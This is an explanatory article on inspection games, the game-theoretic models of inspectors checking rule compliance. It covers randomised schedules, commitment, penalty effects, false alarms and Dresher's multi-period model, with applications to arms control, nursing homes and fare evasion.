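# Inspection games: whether unpredictable inspection schedules deter evaders, in theory and in the field

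## What an inspection game is and what makes a schedule predictable

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector, who checks whether another party follows a rule, and an inspectee, who must follow the rule but may gain by breaking it. The inspector can't make enough visits to check everything. For example, a regulator might be able to visit a metal-plating works on only one day in five. The firm saves $1,000 each day it leaves its waste water untreated, but pays a $6,000 fine if the regulator visits that day. A visit reveals only what the firm is doing that day. The regulator chooses which days to visit, and the firm chooses which days to treat its water.

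This is a game because the inspector can make only a limited number of visits. The firm would always comply if it were inspected every day and never comply if it were never inspected. Otherwise, its best choice on a given day depends on whether it expects a visit, and the inspector's best use of a visit depends on when the inspector expects a violation. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, likewise defines the subject by an inspector with limited resources, a legal obligation, and an incentive to violate it. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, distinguish inspection games from two related problems. Quality control has no adversary, since nobody times a machine's faults to avoid inspection. A search problem has an adversary, such as a submarine escaping a destroyer, but the submarine breaks no rule by hiding.

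### Payoffs, strategies and commitment

A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one party. If a day of compliance counts as zero, the firm's payoff for a violation is 1,000 on a day without a visit and minus 5,000 on a day with one. The inspector's payoffs need not be in money. A typical inspector prefers compliance to a caught violation and a caught violation to a missed one, and would rather not pay for a wasted trip.

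A pure strategy is a definite plan, such as "visit on Thursday" or "dump on Monday". A mixed strategy is a random choice among several pure strategies, each with a set probability, made with a die or a random-number generator. An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium) is a pair of strategies, one for each side, where neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

At the plating works no pair of pure strategies has that property. If the inspector is sure to come, the firm treats its water, but then the inspector would rather save the trip. If the inspector is sure to stay away, the firm dumps, but then the inspector would rather come. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes the same cycle between ticket inspectors and passengers on public transport. The equilibrium of such a game is therefore in mixed strategies, where each side randomizes with probabilities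 that leave the other nothing to gain by preferring one action to another.

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side wins, the other loses. This assumption makes the mathematics much easier and fits some cases fairly well. Ferguson and Melolidakis use it in *On the Inspection Game* for a customs inspector and a smuggler, where the inspector wins one unit for a catch and the smuggler loses one. It fits treaties badly because when a state is caught cheating, both the state and the inspecting agency, whose first aim was to prevent cheating, are worse off than if the state had complied. False alarms also harm both sides.

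Commitment is the power to bind oneself publicly to a strategy before the other side chooses. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, gave this power to the inspector alone, because the other party has already promised to obey and can hardly threaten openly to break that promise. The inspector announces the probability of an inspection but keeps the date secret. Von Stengel calls this inspector leadership and shows, in a model with several periods, that it benefits the inspector. The inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain, whereas without the announcement it would sometimes violate. The announcement has to be credible, because an inspector who expects the firm to comply is tempted to skip the inspection, and a firm that suspects this will go back to dumping.

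### Frequency, predictability and notice

A regulator can independently change three properties of an inspection schedule, which people who recommend "random" or "surprise" inspection often confuse. Frequency is the average number of visits in a given period. Predictability is how well the inspectee can predict the next visit from the calendar or from past visits. Notice is whether the inspector gives warning of a visit.

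The inspection hazard measures predictability as the chance of a visit in the next short period (here, the next day), given that none has come since the last one. Three calendars for the plating works average one visit in five days. On the first, the inspector comes every fifth day. On the second, the inspector comes on one day drawn at random from each block of five. On the third, the inspector makes a fresh draw every morning, with a one-in-five chance of a visit that day. The table gives the chance of a visit on each day of a block if none has yet come in that block.

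| Day of the block | Every fifth day | One random day per block | One-in-five draw every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |

On the second calendar, the chance of a visit drops to zero once the visit has taken place and stays there until the next block begins. On the third calendar, the chance stays the same regardless of what has happened before.

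Now suppose the firm knows which calendar the inspector uses and sees each visit. With a fine of $6,000, it gains by dumping on any day when the chance of a visit is below one in six. Under the fixed calendar, it dumps on four days out of five. Under the block calendar, it complies until the visit and dumps for the rest of the block, an average of two days in five. Under the daily draw, it never dumps. The inspector makes the same number of visits, on average, in all three cases.

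These counts depend on the fine. Under the daily draw, the firm faces the same one-in-five chance of a visit every day. With a $4,500 fine, that chance costs it $900 on average, which is less than it saves by dumping, so it dumps every day. With the same fine, it still complies on the fifth day under the fixed calendar, and it dumps on three days in five under the block calendar.

They also depend on what the firm knows. A firm that doesn't know where the blocks begin can still count the days since the last visit. For that firm, the hazard on the block calendar is 4 percent on the day after a visit and one third on the fifth day, and a visit is certain by the ninth. The block calendar is therefore partly predictable even to a firm that knows only its own history of visits, while the daily draw is equally unpredictable to every firm.

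Regulators use schedules near both ends of this range. In *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) contrast restaurant hygiene programmes, which typically rely on random visits, with the "A checks" on aircraft, which fall due every 400 to 600 flight hours. They point out that a firm that knows the dates in advance has a strong incentive to look good for the visit but a weak incentive to maintain that standard afterwards.

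A pure daily draw is awkward to staff. Over 250 working days it yields 50 visits on average, but the total could easily fall anywhere from about 37 to 63, and the chance of no visit in a given run of ten days is about one in nine. As a compromise, Rossi, Prestwich and Tarim (2014), in *Statistical Constraints*, had a computer draw up a year's plan for ten sites and five inspectors, with 25 one-day visits to each site. They rejected any plan whose gaps between visits failed a statistical test of being "memoryless", their word for a schedule on which past visits don't help predict the next. (Their stated target is one visit every five days, though 25 visits in a year come nearer to one in fifteen.) They also capped the gap between visits at 36 days. The cap and the fixed total make the schedule a little more predictable, because staff at a site can tell that a visit is due after 36 days without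 one, and that no more will come until the new year once they have counted 25.

Predictability is separate from notice, because an inspectee can foresee an unannounced visit. Nursing homes in the United States are the best-documented case. State agencies inspect them on behalf of the federal government, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Unannounced surveys* (2012) requires every standard survey, as the rules call an inspection, to come without warning. The responsible federal agency also reviews each state's scheduling every year to make sure that homes can't predict visits from it. For home health agencies, the eCFR's *Unannounced surveys* requires that surveys be unannounced and that their timing be "as unpredictable" as possible.

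States must survey each nursing home every nine to 15 months, with a statewide average of 12, according to the Center for Medicare Advocacy's summary of the law. A home that has just been surveyed can therefore expect months without another survey, even if the state keeps the next date secret. Under the federal manual, as summarised in NursingHome411's *Guide Survey Process* (2021), states should change the order in which they visit the homes in an area and vary the time of day, weekday and time of month from one survey to the next. These steps make the date harder to predict within the permitted window, but they don't change the window.

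The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in *Nursing Home Quality* that about a third of the most recent state surveys were still predictable in their timing, so homes could hide problems if they chose to. Its later report, *Nursing Homes*, tabulates the share of homes surveyed within 15 days of the anniversary of their last survey, a crude measure of predictability that anyone with a list of dates can compute. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi find in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that homes respond to the pattern, reducing their effort after a visit and increasing it as the next one approaches.

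Conversely, an inspector might draw the day by lot and then telephone the evening before. The firm can't predict the date a week ahead, but it has a night to prepare. Whether the call ruins the inspection depends on how quickly the firm can clean up. One night is enough to switch on a treatment plant but far too short to retrain a workforce. Inspectees can also find out about an inspection without being told. Avenhaus writes that habitual fare dodgers in Munich often recognised the ticket inspectors before the inspectors could start work.

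### Where the models came from

The study of inspection games began with arms control, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection in the early 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, a RAND Corporation memorandum, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should spread a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events, such as tremors that could be secret nuclear tests or weapons coming off an assembly line under a production limit. Avenhaus and Krieger regard his model as probably the first genuine inspection game in the open literature. Maschler's work on commitment followed in 1966.

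Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide the field's history into phases. Until about 1968, analysts worked mainly on the test ban and paid little attention to measurement error. That changed with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, because its verification rests on material accountancy, in which inspectors compare a plant's books with its physical stock of nuclear material and judge whether measurement error can explain the difference. Analysts then added statistics to their models, including the risk of accusing an honest operator. From 1985, they worked on problems raised by new treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons, and by the perceived failures of the non-proliferation system in Iraq and North Korea.

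Meanwhile, the models spread to civilian enforcement. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys work on auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance, and von Stengel's list adds tax audits and fare evasion. Ferguson and Melolidakis describe a case very similar to the plating works. A firm with several truckloads of toxic waste can pay for legal disposal or dump a load in the river, and the inspector has enough staff to watch on only some days. For public transport, Escalona and colleagues proposed in 2024 that operators draw each day's patrol plan at random from a set of plans with fixed probabilities. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of fare inspection, places this proposal among the models in which the inspector commits first.

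It is less clear how widely these models are used in practice. Avenhaus and Krieger trace most inspection models to a practical problem, but they found no application in the open literature for one well-studied family, which models customs patrols against smugglers crossing a strait. They suspect that some applications exist but remain confidential.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

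A theorem establishes only what follows from its assumptions. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) points out that the standard solution assumes perfectly rational players who deliberately randomise to leave the opponent indifferent. Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave that way, and can change the timing of inspections while holding their number fixed, though the stakes are small and the subjects have no business to protect. In a field trial, a regulator randomly assigns schedules to real inspectees, so a difference in conduct beyond what chance would produce must come from the schedule, but the trial shows this only for that regulator's penalties and the range of frequencies tested. Administrative records cover thousands of sites over many years, but inspectors choose whom to visit and record only what they find. *Visible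 or Covert?* relays a warning from Egu and Bonnel that visible ticket checks may understate fare evasion, because passengers without tickets avoid them. Working inspection systems can prove that an agency is able to run a random schedule with real staff and travel times, but they seldom show what the inspectees would have done under a different schedule.

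## One inspection, one chance to violate: why both sides randomise

In the simplest inspection game, the inspectee has one chance to break a rule and the inspector decides once whether to check. They choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other. Suppose that if a violation goes undetected, the inspectee gains 10 and the inspector loses 10. The inspector loses 2 by inspecting, and an inspection always catches a violation in time to prevent the harm. An inspectee who is caught loses 40. In each cell of the table, the first number is the inspector's payoff and the second is the inspectee's.

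| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −2, 0 | −2, −40 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |

### Solving the game

As at the plating works, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the inspectee is sure to comply, the inspector saves 2 by staying away, and the inspectee can then gain 10 by violating. If the inspectee is sure to violate, the inspector would rather inspect and lose 2 than stay away and lose 10, and the inspectee would then rather comply than lose 40.

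If the inspector inspects with probability p, an inspectee that violates gains 10 with probability 1 − p and loses 40 with probability p, for an average payoff of 10 − 50p. Compliance earns zero, so the inspectee is indifferent when 10 − 50p = 0, which gives p = 0.2. It would always violate if p were lower and always comply if p were higher.

If the inspectee violates with probability q, the inspector loses 10q on average by staying away and 2 by inspecting, whatever the inspectee does. These losses are equal when q = 0.2. The inspection and violation probabilities match only because of the numbers in this example. In general, the inspection probability is the inspectee's gain divided by the gain plus the penalty (10/50), and the violation probability is the cost of an inspection divided by the harm it prevents (2/10). The plating works' threshold of one in six comes from the first formula,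 with a gain of $1,000 and a net loss of $5,000.

Over 100 such occasions, the inspector makes 20 inspections and the inspectee violates 20 times, on average. The inspector catches four of those violations and misses 16. The inspector loses 40 from the inspections and 160 from the missed violations, a total of 200, or 2 per occasion. An inspector who checked every time would also lose 2 per occasion but would suffer no violations. Randomising in this way therefore saves the inspector nothing, although it is the only equilibrium.

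The equilibrium can look odd, because an indifferent party has no reason to pick one probability over another. It is easier to accept as a description of many inspectees than of one. If one firm in five violates and the inspector can't tell which, the inspector faces the same risk as if every firm violated with probability 0.2. Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013), in *Inspection and crime prevention*, read the violation probability in both ways. Departures from the equilibrium also create some pressure back towards it. If 30 percent of firms violated, the inspector would lose 3 by staying away and only 2 by inspecting, so the inspector would inspect more and firms would no longer gain by violating.

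### Why a heavier penalty may not reduce violations

Suppose the legislature raises the penalty from 40 to 90. A violation now earns 10 − 100p on average, so the inspectee is indifferent when p = 0.1. The violation probability stays at 0.2 because it depends only on the inspector's costs, which haven't changed.

| Average over 100 occasions | Penalty of 40 | Penalty of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 20 | 10 |
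| Violations | 20 | 20 |
| Violations caught | 4 | 2 |
| Violations missed | 16 | 18 |
| Inspector's total loss | 200 | 200 |

The heavier penalty halves the number of inspections, but the inspectee breaks the rule as often as before. Missed violations rise slightly, and the extra harm exactly offsets what the inspector saves on visits. To reduce violations in this model, a government has to change the inspector's payoffs. For example, if an inspection cost 1 instead of 2, the violation probability would fall to 0.1.

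This result is best known from *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990), in which the political scientist George Tsebelis modelled crime as a game between criminals and the police. Earlier writers had explained crime either by social conditions or by the criminal's calculation of costs and benefits. The economist Gary Becker took the second approach in 1968 and concluded that the best deterrent combines a maximum penalty with minimum effort at detection. According to Spengler's paper on corruption, Tsebelis replied that this holds only when the chance of detection is set outside the model. Police officers choose how hard to look, and their choice depends on what they expect criminals to do. Tsebelis used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent as part of nature, like the weather on Crusoe's island. Some economists have since built this criticism into their models.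 In *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), officers and thieves both choose their locations at random, and the probability of arrest depends on both choices.

The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on several assumptions about the inspector, including that the inspector responds to the heavier penalty by inspecting less often. If the inspector keeps inspecting with probability 0.2 after the penalty rises to 90, the inspectee loses 10 on average by violating, and so stops. Violations resume only when the inspection probability falls to 0.1.

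Many inspectors can't make that adjustment. Suppose a fixed staff can cover 15 percent of occasions. With a penalty of 40, inspectees gain 2.5 on average from a violation, so they all violate. With a penalty of 90, they lose 5 on average, so they all comply. The visits continue even then, because the staff are paid whether or not they go out, and so the higher penalty deters violations, as Becker supposed.

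The paradox also holds only if the inspector gains nothing from the penalty. In Avenhaus's model of ticket checks in Munich, the transport association keeps the fines. The share of passengers who travel without a ticket is then the cost of a check divided by the fine. With an invented fare of 2, fine of 40 and cost of 1 per check, the association checks 5 percent of passengers and 2.5 percent travel without a ticket. Doubling the fine halves both figures. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also give the fine to the inspector, and in their solution a larger fine means fewer violations. If the inspector in the main example kept the penalty, the violation probability would be 0.04 with a penalty of 40 and 0.02 with a penalty of 90.

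The Munich model also predicts that, in equilibrium, fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that the ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost, even though Avenhaus found that the rate of checks was roughly the one the model recommends. Avenhaus attributes the shortfall to dodgers who recognise inspectors in time, and to large differences in how often, when and how long passengers travel, which the inspectors did not properly take into account.

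Other critics questioned the two-player, one-shot form of the game. In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, 1990), Bianco argues that the players should meet repeatedly, Ordeshook argues that there should be more than two, and Tsebelis responds. Repetition alone doesn't remove the paradox, because both sides can keep playing the one-shot equilibrium forever, but it does make other equilibria possible. An inspector who expects to return has a reason to keep the inspection probability slightly above 0.2 even when everyone complies. Skipping a visit saves 2 once, but if inspectees notice and go back to the one-shot equilibrium, the inspector loses about 1.6 more on every later occasion. Andreozzi pursued a related idea by making the inspector a leader whose policy the inspectees learn before they act.

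Evolutionary models drop the assumption that inspectees calculate. In the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, people occasionally compare themselves with others and copy those who are doing better. With the numbers used here, violators do better than compliers whenever the inspection probability is below 0.2, so violation spreads, and above 0.2 it declines. If the inspector also shifts gradually towards whichever action has been paying better, the standard equations for such processes (the replicator dynamics) make the violation and inspection rates cycle endlessly. The average violation rate over a full cycle is still 0.2 whatever the penalty, so the paradox holds on average, though not in any particular year.

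Kolokoltsov and colleagues also consider an inspector who takes into account how enforcement today affects crime later. Kolokoltsov and Yang (2015), in *Inspection games in a mean field setting*, return to inspectees who calculate, but now the inspector faces a very large number of them. The inspector spends more when the average level of crime is higher, so each inspectee's risk depends on what all the others do, though no single inspectee can noticeably change the average.

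Tsebelis's result is thus most plausible for an inspector who can freely cut visits, keeps none of the fines and has no reputation to protect. It is useful in practice as a warning to governments that raise a penalty and then let the inspectorate shrink. Experimenters have since tested the result on people in laboratories.

### Inspector leadership

Suppose the inspector can now commit to an announced inspection probability, as in Maschler's model. The table shows the result for several announced probabilities, with the original penalty of 40.

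| Announced probability | Inspectee's average payoff from violating | Inspectee's choice | Inspector's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | Violates | 9.20 |
| 0.19 | 0.5 | Violates | 8.48 |
| 0.21 | −0.5 | Complies | 0.42 |
| 0.25 | −2.5 | Complies | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | −40.0 | Complies | 2.00 |

When the inspection probability is just over 0.2, the inspector's only loss comes from visiting on about one occasion in five, because there are no violations. The average loss falls from 2 in the game without commitment to about 0.4. The inspectee's payoff is zero in both games, so commitment helps the inspector without hurting the inspectee. The inspection probability hardly changes, so nearly all of the improvement comes from the inspectee, who now always complies instead of violating one time in five.

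An inspectee who is almost indifferent will still comply if it cares only about its payoff. With an announcement of 0.21, violating is worse than complying by only 0.5, but that is reason enough. At exactly 0.2, the inspectee is indifferent and could do either. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose what suits the inspector, and noted that the inspector could otherwise announce slightly more than 0.2. Von Stengel turns this remark into a proof. If the inspectee violated at 0.2, the inspector would do better with a slightly higher announcement, but for any such announcement, one closer to 0.2 would be better still, so the inspector would have no best choice. The game therefore has an equilibrium only if the inspectee complies at 0.2.

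Real inspectors don't know the inspectee's gain and penalty that precisely, and announcing too low a probability is much worse than announcing one that is too high. The inspector's loss is about 20 times as large at 0.19 as at 0.21. An inspectee who would gain 12 instead of 10 still violates at 0.21, and stops only when the probability exceeds 0.23. Announcing 0.25 deters that inspectee too, and increases the inspector's loss by only 0.08 compared with 0.21. A cautious inspector should therefore announce a rate with some margin above the estimated threshold.

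The problem is harder when one rate has to fit inspectees with very different incentives. Avenhaus and Krieger recall a dispute at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that states keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For a single state, choosing enough inspection to make compliance worthwhile means choosing a probability of detection. Some administrators wanted to express the requirement for several states at once in the same technical way. The American statistician Carl A. Bennett said they were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

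Commitment also changes the effect of a heavier penalty. With a penalty of 90, the inspector needs to announce an inspection probability only slightly above 0.1, and the average loss falls to about 0.2. There are no violations with either penalty, so the heavier one now only saves the inspector money.

All of this depends on the inspectee believing the announcement, even though the inspector could save 2 by skipping the next visit. Von Stengel has the inspector decide on each visit with a "roulette wheel" or another device whose probabilities the inspectee can verify. A treaty could prescribe the overall frequency of visits and a public device of this kind. Software that schedules security patrols also relies on attackers believing the announced probabilities.

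Another way is to have someone other than the inspector decide how often to inspect. Avenhaus and Krieger write that the international community agrees on how often the IAEA inspects and funds the inspections accordingly. An agency already funded for a fixed number of visits gains little by skipping them.

A record of past visits can also support the promise, but a single inspectee learns slowly from its own record. If the inspection probability is 0.21, it has nearly a one-in-ten chance of going ten occasions without a visit, so such a gap doesn't show that the inspector has stopped. A hundred firms that compare notes should count about 21 visits per occasion, and would soon notice if the number fell to ten.

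Successful leadership is politically difficult because inspectors who never catch anyone look unnecessary. Avenhaus reports a related complaint from arms control officials that analysts always assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. The reply is that compliance is an equilibrium only if a violation would leave the state worse off, and analysts can check that only by working out what would follow from a violation.

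### False alarms and missed violations

In the model so far, an inspection always reveals the truth. Real inspectors miss some violations and accuse some innocent inspectees. Statisticians call a false alarm an error of the first kind and a missed violation an error of the second kind.

Missed violations are the easier of the two to include. Suppose an inspection catches a violation only half the time, and a missed violation does its full harm. An inspection probability of 0.4 then gives the inspectee the same 0.2 chance of getting caught as before. Each inspection prevents only half as much harm on average, so the violation probability in the game without commitment also doubles to 0.4. With commitment, the inspector has to announce an inspection probability just over 0.4 and loses about 0.8.

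If an inspection catches fewer than one violation in five, even constant inspection won't deter this inspectee. Avenhaus shows that, in general, an inspectee who is certain of an inspection complies only if the chance that it misses a violation is below 1/(1 + gain/penalty), which is 0.8 here. An inspector whose inspections miss violations more often than that needs better instruments or a heavier penalty, since more visits can't help.

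False alarms can weaken deterrence even when inspections are free. Avenhaus sets up a treaty game in which verification costs nothing and detects violations often enough to deter them. The state complies if there are no false alarms, but if they can occur, certain compliance is no longer an equilibrium, because an inspector who was sure of it would stop verifying to avoid accusing an innocent state. The cost of a false alarm gives the inspector a reason not to inspect, as the cost of a visit does in the main example. The state again violates with some probability, which rises with the frequency and cost of false alarms.

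Suppose an inspector always takes one reading of a firm's waste water. Readings vary by chance around the true level in a bell curve, and an illegal discharge raises the average reading by one standard deviation, the usual measure of that variation. The inspector raises an alarm when the reading passes a cut-off. The inspector can set a higher cut-off to reduce false alarms, but will then miss more violations.

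In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson found the best way to make this trade-off. Among all tests with a given false-alarm rate, the one that catches the most violations raises an alarm when the observed data are sufficiently more likely under a violation than under compliance. For the waste water, this test is a cut-off on the reading. Their result doesn't determine which false-alarm rate the inspector should choose. It also assumes that the inspector knows what a violation looks like in the data, but an inspectee can choose how to violate. The firm might discharge everything in an hour or a little every day.

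In their 2002 survey, Avenhaus and colleagues deal with both gaps by adding an opponent to the statistical test. They split the game into two parts, a method Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe in detail.

The first part assumes that the inspectee has decided to violate and holds the false-alarm rate fixed. The inspectee picks the method of violation that is hardest to detect, and the inspector picks the test most likely to detect it. Because only detection is at stake, this part is zero-sum even though the whole game isn't, and it requires no estimate of fines or harm. Its solution is the lowest chance of a missed violation that the inspector can guarantee at that false-alarm rate. Repeating the calculation for every false-alarm rate gives a curve of the best available trade-offs between false alarms and missed violations.

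The second part brings back the payoffs to determine which point on the curve the inspector should choose and whether the inspectee violates at all. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, solve it for an inspector who announces the test in advance. The best false-alarm rate makes the inspectee indifferent between complying and violating. At a lower rate, the test misses violations often enough that the inspectee violates, while a higher rate leads to more false accusations without improving deterrence.

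Suppose a false alarm costs the waste-water firm 5, with the gain still 10 and the penalty still 40. The firm is indifferent between complying and violating when the cut-off is about 1.83 standard deviations above the normal level, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3.4 percent and a detection rate of about 20 percent. A complying firm then loses 0.17 on average through false alarms, and a violating firm loses the same on average after gains and penalties. With a penalty of 90, the inspector can raise the cut-off to about 2.28, which lowers the false-alarm rate to 1.1 percent. A heavier penalty therefore reduces false accusations against innocent firms, provided that the cost of a false alarm stays the same.

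Scientists often set the false-alarm rate by convention, commonly at 5 or 1 percent. At 5 percent, this inspector would catch 26 percent of violations, which would deter the firm but cause more false alarms than necessary. At 1 percent, the inspector would catch only 9 percent, and a violation would earn the firm about 5.4 on average, giving it a reason to break the law even though the stricter rate looks fairer to it. Avenhaus and Krieger make the same objection to conventional rates in nuclear safeguards, where a false alarm can have serious consequences for both sides, so the inspector has to weigh those consequences directly.

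Avenhaus and Okada extend the method to readings that arrive one after another. If neither side cares when an alarm comes, only the overall chances of a false alarm and of a missed violation matter, and the inspector can wait for all the readings before deciding. When early detection matters, as it often does, they replace these two error rates with the average time until an alarm under compliance and under violation.

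In these models the inspectee can choose a violation that is hard to see, but it can't tamper with the evidence afterwards. *Reasonable Doubt and Beyond* (Liu, 2018) studies an inspector who must reach a verdict on evidence that the inspectee has tried to conceal. In that setting, an inspector who cares more about convicting the guilty may, in equilibrium, acquit more of both the guilty and the innocent.

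## Spreading a few inspections over many periods

An inspector with a yearly budget must decide how many visits to make and when to make them. Each visit has a drawback beyond the expense of the trip, because an inspectee who has seen it knows that one fewer remains. Dresher modelled this problem in 1962, and many later authors have extended the model.

### Dresher's game

The game lasts n periods. The inspector can make m visits, and the inspectee may violate at most once. In each period both sides choose at the same time, and a visit catches a violation only if both happen in the same period. The inspectee sees every visit and knows how many are left. The game is zero-sum, and the inspector scores 1 for a catch, −1 for an undetected violation and 0 if the inspectee never violates.

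If the inspector has no visits left, the inspectee violates safely and the inspector scores −1. If the inspector has at least as many visits left as there are periods, the inspector can check every period, so the inspectee complies and the score is 0. From any other position, one period of play either settles the score or leads to a shorter game of the same kind. An analyst can therefore start with the shortest games and work up to longer ones, solving one two-by-two table at a time.

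Take two periods and one visit. The table gives the inspector's score for each pair of choices in the first period.

| First period | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The −1 in the top row arises because the inspector has used the only visit, so the inspectee violates in the second period. The 0 arises because the inspector still has a visit for the second period, which deters the inspectee from violating.

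If the inspector visits in the first period with probability p, the average score is −p against compliance and p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against a violation. The two are equal when p = 1/3, which gives a score of −1/3. This is the value of the game, because the inspector can guarantee it and the inspectee can prevent anything better by violating in the first period with probability 1/3.

With three periods and one visit, the only entry that changes is the one where the inspector waits and the inspectee complies. They then go on to the two-period game, which is worth −1/3. The inspector's average payoff is now −p − (1 − p)/3 against compliance and still 2p − 1 against a violation. These are equal when p = 1/4, which gives a value of −1/2.

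Dresher found a formula for any number of periods and visits. If C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the value is

−C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)].

For two periods and one visit this is −1/(1 + 2) = −1/3, and for three periods it is −2/(1 + 3) = −1/2, as above. Von Stengel adds the inspection probability, which Dresher did not work out. It is the sum in brackets for n − 1 periods and m − 1 visits, divided by the same sum for n periods and m visits.

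The inspector tends to delay the visit, because the inspectee can violate without risk of inspection in any periods that remain after it, and a visit in the last period leaves none. In the three-period game, the probability of a visit is 1/4 in the first period, 1/4 in the second and 1/2 in the third.

The inspector loses partly because the inspectee can see and count the visits. If the inspectee couldn't see them, the inspector could spread them evenly at random, and a violation in any period would coincide with a visit with probability m/n. One visit in two periods would then just deter the inspectee, and the inspector would score 0 instead of −1/3. The table compares the two cases over ten periods.

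| Visits in ten periods | Score if the inspectee sees the visits | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.82 | −0.80 |
| 2 | −0.64 | −0.60 |
| 3 | −0.48 | −0.40 |
| 4 | −0.33 | −0.20 |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0 |

An inspector who decides independently in each period whether to inspect, with probability m/n and no fixed total, also achieves the scores in the last column. The inspectee then cannot use past visits to predict future ones, but the inspector's workload is uncertain, as with the daily draw at the plating works.

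Fixing the total number of visits hurts the inspector less when there are more periods. With visits for half the periods, the inspector scores −0.33 over two periods, −0.20 over ten, −0.15 over 20 and −0.07 over 100. Splitting the same visits into short blocks hurts the inspector much more. Suppose an inspector has ten visits for 20 days but must use exactly one in every two days. The inspectee can wait for a block in which the visit comes on the first day and violate on the second. Solving this game by the same method gives a score of −0.83 instead of −0.15. A quota of one visit per week or month, which managers may like because it keeps the work even, can therefore lose much of the benefit of choosing days at random.

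The size of the penalty also matters. With the earlier gain of 10 and penalty of 40, one visit in five periods is just enough to deter an inspectee who can't see the visit. An inspectee who can see it gains about 4.4 on average. But if an inspectee who gets caught only loses the gain, with no further penalty, seeing the visits makes no difference. The inspector then does best to make every set of m periods equally likely, and the inspectee can do no better by waiting for a visit than by violating at once.

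### More than one violation

Dresher's inspectee violates at most once, but a real violator may do so repeatedly. Von Stengel lets the inspectee violate up to k times, with a different reward each time. For example, a state might steal nuclear material in several small amounts and gain by far the most from the theft that gives it enough for a bomb. The game ends the first time the inspectee is caught, because von Stengel assumes that a known violator will face much closer surveillance. The inspectee keeps its earlier rewards.

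In this extension, after a period without a visit, the inspector doesn't know whether a theft took place. But solving one small table at a time assumes that both sides know exactly which game they are playing next. If the inspector's best probability depended on the number of thefts so far, the inspector couldn't use the solution in practice.

Von Stengel proves that the inspector's plan doesn't depend on the number of intended violations. With three periods, one visit and two intended violations of equal worth, the inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/4, just as with one intended violation. The inspectee, however, violates in the first period with probability 5/12 instead of 1/4, and its average gain rises from 1/2 to 3/4. The inspector can use the same plan throughout because the formula uses only the numbers of periods and visits left. If the inspectee has already carried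 out all its intended violations, the inspector's actions no longer matter, so the inspector can act as if one violation were still to come.

The order of the rewards affects the inspectee's gain but not the inspector's plan. If the first of two thefts is worth 1 and the second 10, the inspectee gains an average of 3 in the three-period game. If the larger reward comes first, the average gain is 5.25, because the inspectee has more chances to complete one theft than two. Treaties that protect against a slow accumulation of material therefore have an advantage over rules that someone can break profitably in a single act.

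The result holds only if the penalty is a fixed multiple of the reward at stake, so an inspectee caught in a theft worth ten times as much must lose ten times as much. Von Stengel proves that no other penalty makes the inspector's plan independent of past thefts. A flat fine doesn't meet this condition and makes the game much harder to solve. Maschler asked in 1991 whether the solution for a fully informed inspector could help to solve the game for an uninformed one, and von Stengel leaves the question open. Von Stengel proves the independence algebraically but has not found an intuitive reason for it.

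Sakaguchi studied a version in which the inspectee pays a fine each time it is caught and the game continues. Ferguson and Melolidakis extended it to their toxic-waste firm, with one truckload for every day of the game. In their solution, the inspector visits each day with probability equal to the cost of legal disposal divided by the fine, however many days and visits remain. With 20 days, 20 loads, one visit and a disposal cost of half the fine, the inspector should use the only visit on the first day with probability 1/2.

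This differs from the case for holding visits back because the firm can dump a load every day, so a visit today can catch as much as one next week. The timing also makes little difference. Over the 20 days, the firm expects to pay almost exactly one fine under the best plan and 0.975 of a fine if the inspector gives each day an equal chance. Either way, it pays about a tenth of what it would cost to dispose of all its waste legally, and no choice of date can make up for having only one visit.

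### Announcing the probabilities

Since zero-sum payoffs fit treaties badly, von Stengel also solves a version in which both sides lose something when a violation is caught. Suppose the inspector loses 0.5 from a catch in the game with two periods and one visit, while the inspectee's payoffs stay the same. The inspector still visits in the first period with probability 1/3. Without a commitment, the inspectee violates in the first period with probability 2/3 and at some point in the game with probability 7/9. The inspector loses 0.67 on average.

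If the inspector publicly commits to the same probabilities, the inspectee violates only after seeing the visit. The probability of a violation falls to 1/3, and the inspector's average loss falls to 0.33. The inspectee's payoff doesn't change.

Commitment prevented every violation in the one-period game, but over many periods it prevents only those that the inspector might have caught. The inspectee still violates once the visits have run out, and the inspector can only delay that moment. This is another reason for a treaty to prescribe an average frequency of visits instead of a fixed number.

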